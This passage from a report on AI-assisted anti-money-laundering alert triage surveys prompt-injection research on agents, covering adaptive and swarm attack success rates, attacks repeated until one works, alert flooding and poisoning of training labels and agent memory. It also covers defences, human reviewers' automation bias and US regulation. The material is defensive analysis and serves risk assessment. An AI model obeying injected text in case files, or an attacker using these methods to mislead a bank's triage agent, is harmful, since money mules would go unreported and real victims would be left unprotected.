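In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one, the attack succeeded only if an email assistant marked an urgent message as read and left it out of its summary. The equivalent in a bank would be a fluent summary of the student's case that omits the other suspicious customers who paid the same company. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Criminals usually lack both advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues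 treat the success rates they measured as an upper limit for single-step attacks.

Newer models resist most of the attacks collected in that competition. But criminals can revise an attack that fails, and tests that allow this find much higher success rates. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which covers agents that use web pages, the original attacks succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. With up to 64 attempts per task and revisions between attempts, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79 to 95% against the other five models.

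The same test separated attacks that only changed the agent's answer from attacks that made it change something in an application. Against Sonnet 5, the first kind succeeded on 41% of tasks and the second on 8%. Against GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. This matters for alert triage because summaries and recommendations are answers, so a bank that lets its AI recommend but not act is still exposed to the kind of attack that succeeded more often.

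Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested even newer models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They used 16 AI agents that shared notes and made up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The agents had the harmless goal of making the model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker, a group of agents running on Gemini 4 Argon.

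| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three models have open weights, so a bank can run them on its own computers and keep case files away from an outside provider. On these results, though, they are much easier to mislead.

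The figures overstate the danger because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences around its Gemini models and gave their attackers a score after each attempt, while a criminal might learn only whether a payment went through. The harmless aim could also make attacks easier, because a model is less likely to refuse it. But Argon resisted every attack in the first 150 attempts when the attackers ran on weaker Gemini models, so its 87% depends on the attackers available in 2026, and criminals will have better ones later.

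### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it has a 99% chance of failure. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

If each attempt to manipulate an AI has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 99% after 459 attempts. In a 2024 game, players paid to try to talk an AI agent called Freysa into releasing about $47,000 in cryptocurrency that it had been instructed never to transfer. One succeeded after 482 attempts, according to PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI's Achilles' Heel, Experts Say*.

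Real attack attempts are rarely independent, so assuming independence can overstate or understate the chance that at least one succeeds. Yang and colleagues tried eight attack techniques on each of 107 weaknesses in their simulated workflows. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, an average of 6.7% of attacks succeeded. If the eight techniques had been independent, at least one should have worked on about 43% of the weaknesses (1 − 0.933⁸). At least one worked on only 26%, because successes clustered on the same weaknesses.

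Attackers who learn can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because it assumes a constant chance of success per attempt. It predicts that a model that resisted 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios would resist 320 attempts in about 74%, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 66%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the formula's prediction of 10% matched the measured figure. The formula gives a reasonable first estimate. A bank should distrust any vendor who quotes a success rate per attempt without the number of attempts a criminal could make.

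### Flooding the queue

To flood a bank with alerts, criminals need to control enough accounts or payments to trigger many alerts at once. The attack can work even if the AI reads each case correctly, because the bank may respond to the volume by raising its alert threshold, telling analysts to read faster, or letting the AI close more alerts by itself.

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 alerts a week, 50 of which involve real crime. A criminal then triggers 1,000 extra alerts that are harmless. If the team can still review only 1,000 and picks them at random, it will miss about 25 of the 50 real cases. Ranking the alerts by score helps, unless the criminal has made the harmless ones look more suspicious than the real ones.

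There is little public evidence for this route, and none of it concerns an AI triage system. The nearest case from banking involved a different kind of distraction. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that on Christmas Eve 2012, thieves took more than $900,000 from a Californian company's account at Bank of the West while an attack on the bank's website kept its staff busy.

AI triage could help when criminals flood a bank with alerts, because software can group hundreds of alerts that share a sender or device into one case. The bank should treat a sudden rise in alerts as suspicious. It should also decide in advance never to loosen the rules for closing alerts automatically because of a backlog, since that is what the flood is meant to achieve.

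### Corrupting the outcome labels

A criminal can corrupt the labels that scoring models learn from by influencing how cases end, without breaking into the bank's systems. If a forged invoice persuades an analyst to close an alert, the bank may record the activity as legitimate and train the next model on that record.

Suppose 1,000 past customers with a certain pattern include 110 mules, and false stories get 60 of them cleared. The labels then show 50 mules, so the mule rate appears to be 5% instead of 11%. A model trained on these cases will score the next mule too low. The table of past outcomes that should supply the confidence level in a summary will be wrong by the same amount.

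*SoK* (2026), a review of the security of AI agents in commerce, warns that criminals could poison the data used to train financial agents or corrupt an agent's stored memory. For instance, an agent that saved the note "this company rents out villas" after one forged invoice would carry the mistake into every later case. The review doesn't document such an attack on a bank, but there is a precedent in email. Elie Bursztein of Google reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by marking spam as legitimate.

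The bank can limit the damage by recording why it closed each alert. "Closed, customer's explanation not checked" is a much less reliable label than "closed, booking confirmed by the company". Engineers can leave the less reliable labels out of training, though this shrinks an already small set. They should also test each new model on a fixed set of thoroughly investigated cases, which no recent customer can influence.

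### Why filters alone do not suffice

Many companies sell filters that scan text for prompt injection before a model reads it, and these filters stop some attacks. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge to mislead an email assistant, detectors blocked many attacks that had otherwise succeeded in making the assistant send an email.

Persistent attackers get past filters meant to block malicious text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the defences were filters, and the success rate was over 90% against three of these and 71% against the fourth. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

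Attack success rates depend on the attacker's effort as well as the defence, so a low rate may only mean that nobody tried hard enough. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports rates of up to 50% for adapted attacks on three defences against which Nasr and colleagues reached 71 to 96%, though the two studies also used different models.

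Filters also raise false alarms. The best filter in tests by Yang and colleagues caught 61% of attacks but wrongly flagged 30% of legitimate requests. If 10 of a bank's 1,000 case files contained an attack, a filter with those rates would catch about 6 and wrongly flag about 300 clean files. Only about one in fifty flagged files would contain an attack.

Even a perfect filter for injected instructions would miss forged invoices and shaped transactions, because neither contains an instruction. Filters are cheap enough to be worth having as one layer, but the bank should plan for the attacks they miss.

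### Treating file content as data

The AI should not treat anything in a case file as an instruction. The easy way to apply this principle is to mark text from outside sources and tell the model not to obey it. Nasr and colleagues tested one defense that marks which text to trust and another that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

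Marking fails because the model still reads everything as one run of text. Controlling what reaches the model is safer. Ordinary software could extract the amount, date and payee from the villa invoice, check that the amount is a number and the date is a date, and pass on only those values. The amount could still be false, but a number can't carry an instruction. The bank loses information this way, because the student's explanation is free text and no form has a field for every innocent reason to collect money.

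### Separating the reader from the actor

For free text, the bank can divide the work between two components. The first reads the student's messages, has no tools, and must answer in a fixed form, for example by choosing "travel", "rent", "goods" or "unknown" as the purpose of the payment. The second can change the status of a case but receives only the completed form. An instruction hidden in a message can therefore mislead the first component but cannot reach the second.

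Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that isolate untrusted text in this way. Kurakin and colleagues list two existing designs of this kind, CaMeL and FIDES, among the defences that rely on system security instead of the model's own resistance.

The separation protects actions better than conclusions. An injection can still make the reader choose "travel" when the message doesn't mention travel, and the actor will treat that answer as correct. The injection then has the same effect as a false story, so the actor shouldn't close an alert on the reader's answer alone. If the reader also writes a free-text summary for the analyst, the attack can reach the analyst through it.

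### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises the student's file needs to read that file, but not to open other customers' cases, send email or release payments. If the agent isn't given tools for those actions, an injection can't make it use them.

Ordinary software should enforce the limits on what an agent can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy from outside the model. With Progent in place, standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, and attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. Without it, 19% of attacks on the simulated banking tasks succeeded. The researchers caution that they used one simple adapted attack on one weak model, so the 2.6%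 figure may reflect a weak attack.

Checking the system's output can also work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine set-ups under more than 20,000 attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that inspected each answer before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check suits secrets that software can recognise, such as an account number or the words "SAR filed", but it can't detect a wrong recommendation to close an alert, because "close" is a normal answer.

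Least privilege, like the limits on access across cases, prevents the agent from looking for links to other customers. The bank can instead have ordinary software run that search with a fixed query, which no text in the student's file can alter, and show the result to authorised analysts.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many messages or documents the AI will process for one customer in a given period. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, attackers broke through Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% by the end.

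Criminals can get around a limit on attempts per customer by using more accounts. Twenty accounts with five attempts each bring the chance of success back to 63%, so the bank should count attempts across accounts that share a device, address or counterparty. Criminals can also develop an attack on a public chatbot first, and may then need only one attempt at the bank. In the competition, attacks that had worked on the most resistant model also worked on each of the others 44 to 81% of the time.

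Limits can also hurt honest customers. A worried student might send eight messages and three photographs of the same booking in an afternoon. The bank should pass anything over the limit to a person instead of discarding it, or the limit will exclude facts that could clear the customer.

### Is the villa invoice genuine?

The student's invoice has a logo, a booking number and a photograph of a pool. These details are no longer much evidence that the invoice is genuine, because AI can produce all of them. Checking the invoice against records that the student doesn't control would distinguish a genuine one from a forgery.

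The analyst can start by checking the payee. A company registry shows whether the company exists and when it was founded, and the receiving bank may be able to confirm that the account belongs to the company. An analyst who calls the company should get the phone number from the registry or another independent source, since a forger would print an accomplice's number on the invoice. The analyst must also avoid tipping anyone off, and asking whether a booking exists reveals less than explaining why the bank wants to know.

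Nine payments of $500 make exactly $4,500, so the student seems to have contributed nothing to the holiday. Perhaps the villa cost $5,000 and the student had already paid a $500 deposit. If so, a genuine invoice would list the deposit, and the bank's records would show it leaving the account in March. Someone who forges an invoice after the bank asks questions can't add an old payment to those records. For the same reason, a message about the villa is better evidence if it reached the bank before the alert.

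Suppose the bank makes such checks in the invented example where 20% of mules forge a message. If 90% of genuine explanations pass but only 5% of forged ones do, 2,250 innocent customers and 6 mules pass. The chance that a customer with a message is a mule is 4.6% before the check and about 0.3% if the message passes. But 250 innocent customers fail, perhaps because a small rental company never answered the phone, so a failed check is a reason to investigate further, not proof of forgery.

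Criminals can prepare for these checks. AUSTRAC expects AI to help them create shell companies that appear to be legitimate businesses, and such a company will confirm a booking whether or not it is real. Its age, its other customers and the price of comparable villas are then more informative than its confirmation.

A genuine invoice doesn't settle the matter either, because a mule could book a real villa with stolen money and later ask for a refund to another account. The invoice is evidence of where the $4,500 went, but the analyst has to look at the nine senders to find out where it came from. Friends on a group holiday have often paid each other before, for dinners or rent, and would know what the $500 was for. Nine scam victims would probably have no earlier link to the student, and some may already have reported the payment to their own banks.

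## How well do human reviewers catch the AI's errors?

Most of the checks described so far depend on an analyst to open the source links, look for a missing innocent explanation or phone the villa company. Other industries also rely on people. Of 86 AI agent systems in live use, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, according to a study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). But there is little evidence on how well human review works. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that researchers propose most and evaluate least.

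### Approval and monitoring

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves each decision before anything happens, and a human on the loop, who monitors an AI that acts by itself and intervenes when something looks wrong. A bank can use either arrangement.

In the invented student's case, an analyst in the loop would read the AI's recommendation to close the alert and confirm or reject it. An analyst on the loop would find the alert in a list of the day's closures and could reopen it. That is enough if the AI has only closed the alert, but if it has also released the $4,500, reopening the alert won't bring the money back. FIS says its agent keeps an analyst in the loop, while Starling hasn't disclosed which arrangement it uses.

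### Why people agree with a machine

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first figure or account one receives. An analyst who first reads the words "likely money mule" may see the nine payments as confirmation and the message about the villa as a cover story.

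In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation turns workers into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. For example, an analyst who spends two years confirming the AI's alert closures will have investigated few cases in that time.

### Experiments with planted errors

In the largest of the recent experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counted as an emission, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

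In a bank, a wrong digit corresponds to a wrong payment amount, which ordinary software can catch. The broken rule is closer to an unsupported inference, such as "the student collected funds for a third party". Human reviewers therefore seem to be worst at catching unsupported inferences, the errors the bank most needs them to catch.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who supervised an AI agent that wrote code. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one. Asking analysts about their confidence is therefore a poor way to find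 their mistakes.

Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Bank analysts might catch more of the AI's errors than volunteers would, because they know the work. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support for this. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. In all four, the participants were experts doing their own kind of task, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result.

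Experience only partly protected radiologists from an AI's errors in a study by Dratsch and colleagues. The 27 participants rated mammograms, with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion on 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

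There is little evidence from finance. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 external auditors assessed a company valuation that contained planted errors. Auditors who thought their software was sophisticated leaned further towards the answer they believed their supervisors wanted. This suggests a similar risk at banks whose managers want the alert backlog cleared.

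No experiment appears to have measured how many AI errors bank analysts catch when they review alert summaries. Bagashvili (2025), in *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, ran the experiment closest to alert triage. To compare speed and accuracy, 52 anti-money-laundering employees of a bank in Georgia did two tasks with a language model and two by hand. The AI's answers contained no planted errors, so the experiment can't show how many the staff would catch.

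Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of omissions than of the errors in these experiments, because participants had the faulty figure or code in front of them. An analyst who reads only a summary without the villa message sees no error to correct. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where automation bias makes a doctor unlikely to recover a finding that the AI left out.

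### Rare errors are easier to miss

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images were cancerous, and the students knew this in advance, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous images.

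If reviewers of AI recommendations behave the same way, the AI's remaining errors become harder to catch as it gets more accurate. An analyst who has agreed with 40 recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each of three analysts has a 40% chance of noticing an error, and the majority decides. The chance that at least two of them notice is

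0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 ≈ 0.35, or about 35%.

If three analysts each have a 40% chance of catching an AI error, a majority of them will catch it about 35% of the time, which is worse than one analyst alone. A majority vote lowers accuracy whenever each person is more likely to be wrong than right, and Epping and colleagues found this pattern in their data. If a single objection were enough to escalate the alert, the chance of catching the error would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Both figures assume that the analysts err independently, which people who have read the same summary don't. Escalating after a single objection also sends more innocent customers to a full investigation.

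### What happens when five minutes become one

If 4% of 10,000 AI recommendations are wrong, there are 400 errors. Reviewers who catch 70% of them stop 280, and 120 still pass.

How many errors reviewers catch depends on the kind of error. Suppose 100 of the 400 errors are wrong digits, 100 come from the wrong record and 200 are faulty conclusions. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, reviewers would catch 82 of the wrong digits, 77 of the wrong-record errors and 62 of the faulty conclusions. They would catch 221 in total and miss 179.

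Vendors also promise to shorten the review. In PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, Madhu Nadig, the technology chief of the software company Flagright, claims that AI agents can cut the average alert investigation from five minutes to "maybe a minute". The table shows how this could affect the 10,000 recommendations. Its catch rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured them at either speed.

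| Minutes per review | Total review time | Assumed share of errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 833 hours | 70% | 120 |
| 1 | 167 hours | 70% | 120 |
| 1 | 167 hours | 40% | 240 |
| 1 | 167 hours | 20% | 320 |

If the catch rate fell to 40%, the bank would save 667 hours and let 120 more errors through, one for every five and a half hours saved.

The catch rate might not fall, because Nadig attributes the saving to the time analysts spend collecting data from several systems. If an analyst used to spend four minutes opening screens and one minute thinking, the AI could do the collecting and still leave the analyst a minute to think. But an analyst who collected the records also read them along the way, and might have come across the villa message. A bank should therefore time collecting and thinking separately before it accepts the claim.

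Evidence on the link between time and accuracy is mixed. In the coding experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking. Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between time and accuracy, but slower participants caught more errors once the analysis controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and attitude to AI. They also cite research in which anchoring grew stronger when people had less time to decide.

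### Should an AI close alerts by itself?

Supporters of automatic closure first point to the backlog of alerts. Nadig gives the example of 100,000 waiting alerts, which AI agents could clear in minutes if the alerts were low-risk. Analysts spending five minutes on each would need about 8,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. A money mule can carry on while an alert sits unread, just as they could if an AI had wrongly closed it.

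Another argument is that human analysts are inconsistent. causaLens, a vendor, complains that the logic for deciding alerts "lives in each analyst's head". One analyst might close the student's alert and another might escalate it, and neither the student nor the bank would know why.

Supporters can also point out that adding a person doesn't always improve a decision. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. If an AI is better than the analysts at some type of alert, requiring their approval could make the results worse. The paper also warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't check the AI's work.

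Critics reply that nobody can see the crimes an AI misses. A consistent system also makes the same mistake in every similar case, whereas analysts differ in what they miss. A criminal who discovers the mistake can exploit it until the bank notices.

They also object that automatic closure weakens accountability. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, someone can be held responsible when a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. The manager who approved automatic closure may never have heard of the student and may be unable to explain that decision. An analyst who spends a few seconds on each alert hardly meets the condition either, so the objection also applies to careless human approval.

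Settling the dispute would require knowing how often analysts who work without AI close alerts they should have escalated, but no measured rate appears to be public. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems*, a literature review, finds a critical gap in research on how analysts' trust, fatigue and oversight affect real outcomes. The 51.1% miss rate for cancerous cells suggests that unaided people can miss a large share of rare targets, but results from students looking at cells are weak evidence about trained analysts with a case file.

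Vendors' figures don't fill the gap. In *98% to 1%*, the vendor causaLens claims a false-negative rate of 0% in the early phase of a project at a firm with about 105,000 name-screening alerts a month. The value of that figure depends on how many true matches the test contained and who established that they were true. Comparing a customer's name with a watchlist is also a narrower task than deciding why nine people paid a student.

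Nadig suggests running an agent on past alerts and comparing its decisions with the analysts'. This measures how often they agree, so it misses errors they share. If analysts wrongly closed 50 of 1,000 past alerts and the agent closes the same 50, the comparison counts all 50 as matches. A fairer test would have the agent and ordinary analysts decide alerts that specialists have already investigated thoroughly, without knowing what the specialists found.

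Supporters of automatic closure are right that human review is not a reliable standard, but as critics point out, nobody has publicly shown that the AI is better. The case for automatic closure is strongest where software can verify the reason for closing an alert, such as when the alert duplicates one an analyst has already resolved, and weakest in cases like the student's, where the decision depends on a message the customer wrote.

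### Why wrong closures stay hidden

When the AI wrongly recommends escalating the student's alert, an investigator reads the whole file and may still find the villa message. If the alert is wrongly closed, the review ends there. The mule doesn't complain, and the police don't know that a report should have been filed. The bank may find out only if a victim's bank calls, investigators ask for records, or the same account triggers another alert. Meanwhile, the bank's performance figures improve because it has closed more alerts in less time.

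Records of why the bank closed an alert would help it find such errors later, but American banks don't have to keep them for decisions not to file a SAR. On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators stated in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025, question 4) that the law contains no requirement or expectation that a bank document such a decision. If a bank chooses to do so, "a short, concise statement" will usually suffice, though complex investigations may justify more.

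The agencies describe this as a clarification that changes no legal requirement, but in practice it relaxes expectations. FinCEN had encouraged such records since 2006 without requiring them, and Ballard Spahr's *Suspicious Activity Reports* describes a shift from a recommended practice to an explicitly optional one. The aim was to free staff for work more useful to law enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN And Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs On Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) notes that banks may still want to record the decision when they make it, in case a regulator later challenges it.

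The burden the agencies wanted to reduce is mostly the time people spend writing. When an AI recommends a closure, software can save the recommendation, the list of records it searched and the analyst's decision with almost no extra work. A bank that uses AI should keep that record even though the agencies' answers don't require it, because a statement such as "no suspicious activity found" would give a later reviewer nothing to check.

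### Evidence first, recommendation second

The simplest protection against anchoring is to have the analyst look at the evidence before seeing the AI's conclusion. In the student's case, the software could show the transactions and messages and ask whether anything explains the nine payments. It would display "escalate" only after the analyst had answered.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides indirect evidence. On 122 questions where an AI had low confidence, people who saw its two most likely answers became much more accurate when the AI was right, but didn't meaningfully improve when it was wrong. This difference didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

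In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from West Point, the US military academy, and from the general public committed to an answer before they received AI advice. They switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both rates are low, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether answering first kept them low.

The method takes longer because the analyst has to read the file properly. A bank could reserve it for alerts where a mistake would do the most harm, or apply it to a random share of all alerts to keep analysts in practice.

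Source links are quicker but less dependable. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that source citations are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Links may help people who open them but reassure people who don't, which would explain both findings. The bank can log whether the analyst opened the important links before approving.

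### A written reason for agreeing

Software often makes it easier to agree with the AI than to disagree. Accepting a recommendation may take one click, while rejecting it means filling in a form. Beck and colleagues tested a similar imbalance by requiring half of their participants to type the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants made fewer corrections. They let more wrong figures through but also changed fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A bank that worries more about wrongly closing alerts than about needlessly escalating them should still make rejecting a recommendation as easy as accepting it.

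Requiring reviewers to write a short reason when they agree with the AI would bring the effort of agreeing closer to that of disagreeing. The reason should name a record, for example "villa booking confirmed by the company on 3 May". *Bias in the Loop* doesn't test this remedy. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) says researchers have tried similar devices, called cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Analysts in a hurry will probably paste the same sentence into every case, so the bank should check for repeated reasons.

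Paying reviewers for accuracy may not help. In the same experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though it was only £0.75. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so a bank could make sure that at least some of its reviewers are sceptics.

### Planted errors in the live queue

A bank can mix seeded cases into the analysts' normal work and tell them afterwards whether they caught the error. This measures the catch rate and may also raise it, because analysts encounter errors more often. Epping and colleagues tested the idea with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images were test items with known answers, and participants learned at once whether they had judged them correctly. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the share of cancerous cells among the test items rose from 20% to 50%,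 participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

This is the best evidence for any of the review designs, because it comes from a randomised experiment on working labellers. Copying it exactly would add a lot of work, because a bank would have to add 500 seeded cases to every 1,000 real ones to make a third of the queue test items. It is unknown whether adding only 20 or 50 per 1,000 would have much effect.

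The seeded cases probably need to appear regularly. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had visibly failed in the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, but alertness seems to fade fast. A general warning also has some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't.

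Software has to remove seeded cases before they lead anyone to file a SAR about an invented customer or restrict a real account.

### A second look at closed alerts

Wrongly closed alerts go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. In an independent re-review, a second analyst takes a random sample of closed alerts and decides each one again from the original records, without seeing the AI's summary or the first analyst's decision. Beck and colleagues explain that this independence matters because when several people check work against the same AI suggestion, it influences all of them, and their agreement can make the quality look higher than it is.

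Having a second analyst re-review approved closures finds few errors for the effort. If the AI had recommended closing all 10,000 alerts in the earlier example, and reviewers had rejected only wrong recommendations, they would have approved 9,720 closures, of which 120, or 1.2%, would be wrong. A sample of 100 would contain about one wrong closure, so the bank needs large samples. The second analyst will also miss some errors, for the same reason as the first, so the bank should treat the number found as a minimum.

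### Limits on workload

An analyst with seven hours for reviews can handle 84 alerts a day at five minutes each, or 420 at one minute each. The 400th alert probably gets less attention than the fourth, but no trial appears to have established how many reviews a day is too many. A bank can set its own limit by checking whether analysts catch fewer of the seeded cases late in the day or after a certain number of reviews. It then has to keep to that limit even when a backlog builds up.

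Two AI systems with similar accuracy can require different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from one and 29.6% from the other. On 10,000 alerts, that difference would mean 960 extra reviews, or 80 hours of work at five minutes each.

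## What do regulators and the law require?

The regulators discussed below leave each bank to decide how many AI recommendations an analyst may review in a day and what error rate an AI must stay under. Their texts differ in legal force. A bank that breaks a law can be fined or prosecuted. Supervisory guidance describes what a regulator considers good practice, and an American bank can depart from it without breaking any rule. Examiners, the officials who inspect banks, can also ask about matters that no rule mentions.

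In the hypothetical student's case, the law determines whether the bank must report the $4,500 transfer and how soon. Guidance covers how the bank checks the software that scored the account. An examiner might ask who approved the closure and what that person had read.

### American law applies whoever decides

An American bank must file a SAR within 30 days of first detecting facts that may call for one, or within 60 days if it has no suspect. The duty applies when the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a crime. If the AI summary of the student's case leaves out the three other customers under investigation who paid the same company, the analyst may suspect nothing, but a regulator could argue that the bank had reason to suspect a crime because it held the records.

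Banks must also run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, independent testing, training and an officer in charge. An AI that closes alerts is one of the bank's controls, so the independent testers have to examine it too, even though the requirement does not mention language models. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) points out that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations or the standard for a violation.

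New York goes further by requiring state-chartered banks, under Part 504 of its banking regulations, to test their transaction monitoring before and after they introduce it, document how it detects suspicious activity, and certify their compliance every year. The rule covers Amalgamated Bank, the early user of the FIS agent, because it has a New York charter. The state's financial regulator also issued an AI advisory in May 2026, and Crowell & Moring cite its advice on testing AI-written code.

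A bank that fails to report a real mule risks a penalty, but a federal statute broadly protects it from lawsuits by customers it reports, including those it reports by mistake. Tuning its AI to escalate whenever in doubt therefore reduces the bank's legal risk, while the burden of the extra reports falls on the student and the authorities.

### The April 2026 guidance leaves language models out

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC (which supervises national banks) and the FDIC (which insures deposits) replaced the 2011 guidance that American banks had used to check their scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) also replaces a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

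The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance therefore covers only part of the software that handled the student's alert. It covers the statistical program that scores the account, which counts as a model. It does not cover the fixed rule that flags nine senders in five days, because that rule is not a model. The language model that summarises the file is also out of scope, even though the analyst may rely on its summary more than on the score.

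For the models it does cover, the guidance describes validation, which generally happens before first use and examines a model's reliability and limits. The bank then compares the model's output with real outcomes and keeps monitoring the model. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent of the developers and with enough standing to force a change. Models bought from vendors need the same scrutiny, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

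The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and Amalgamated is much smaller. The guidance is also not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

Banks that use language models still need controls, but the footnote leaves the choice of controls to each bank's own risk management. The OCC's bulletin on the same guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. A bank that introduced a case assistant in the summer of 2026 had no federal model guidance written for that kind of tool.

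### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled this gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The bulletin accompanies a framework that helps examiners evaluate how banks use AI in their normal business. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI, taken from an executive order, and covers the kind of ordinary software banks already use. The OCC states in the framework that it used AI to help prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

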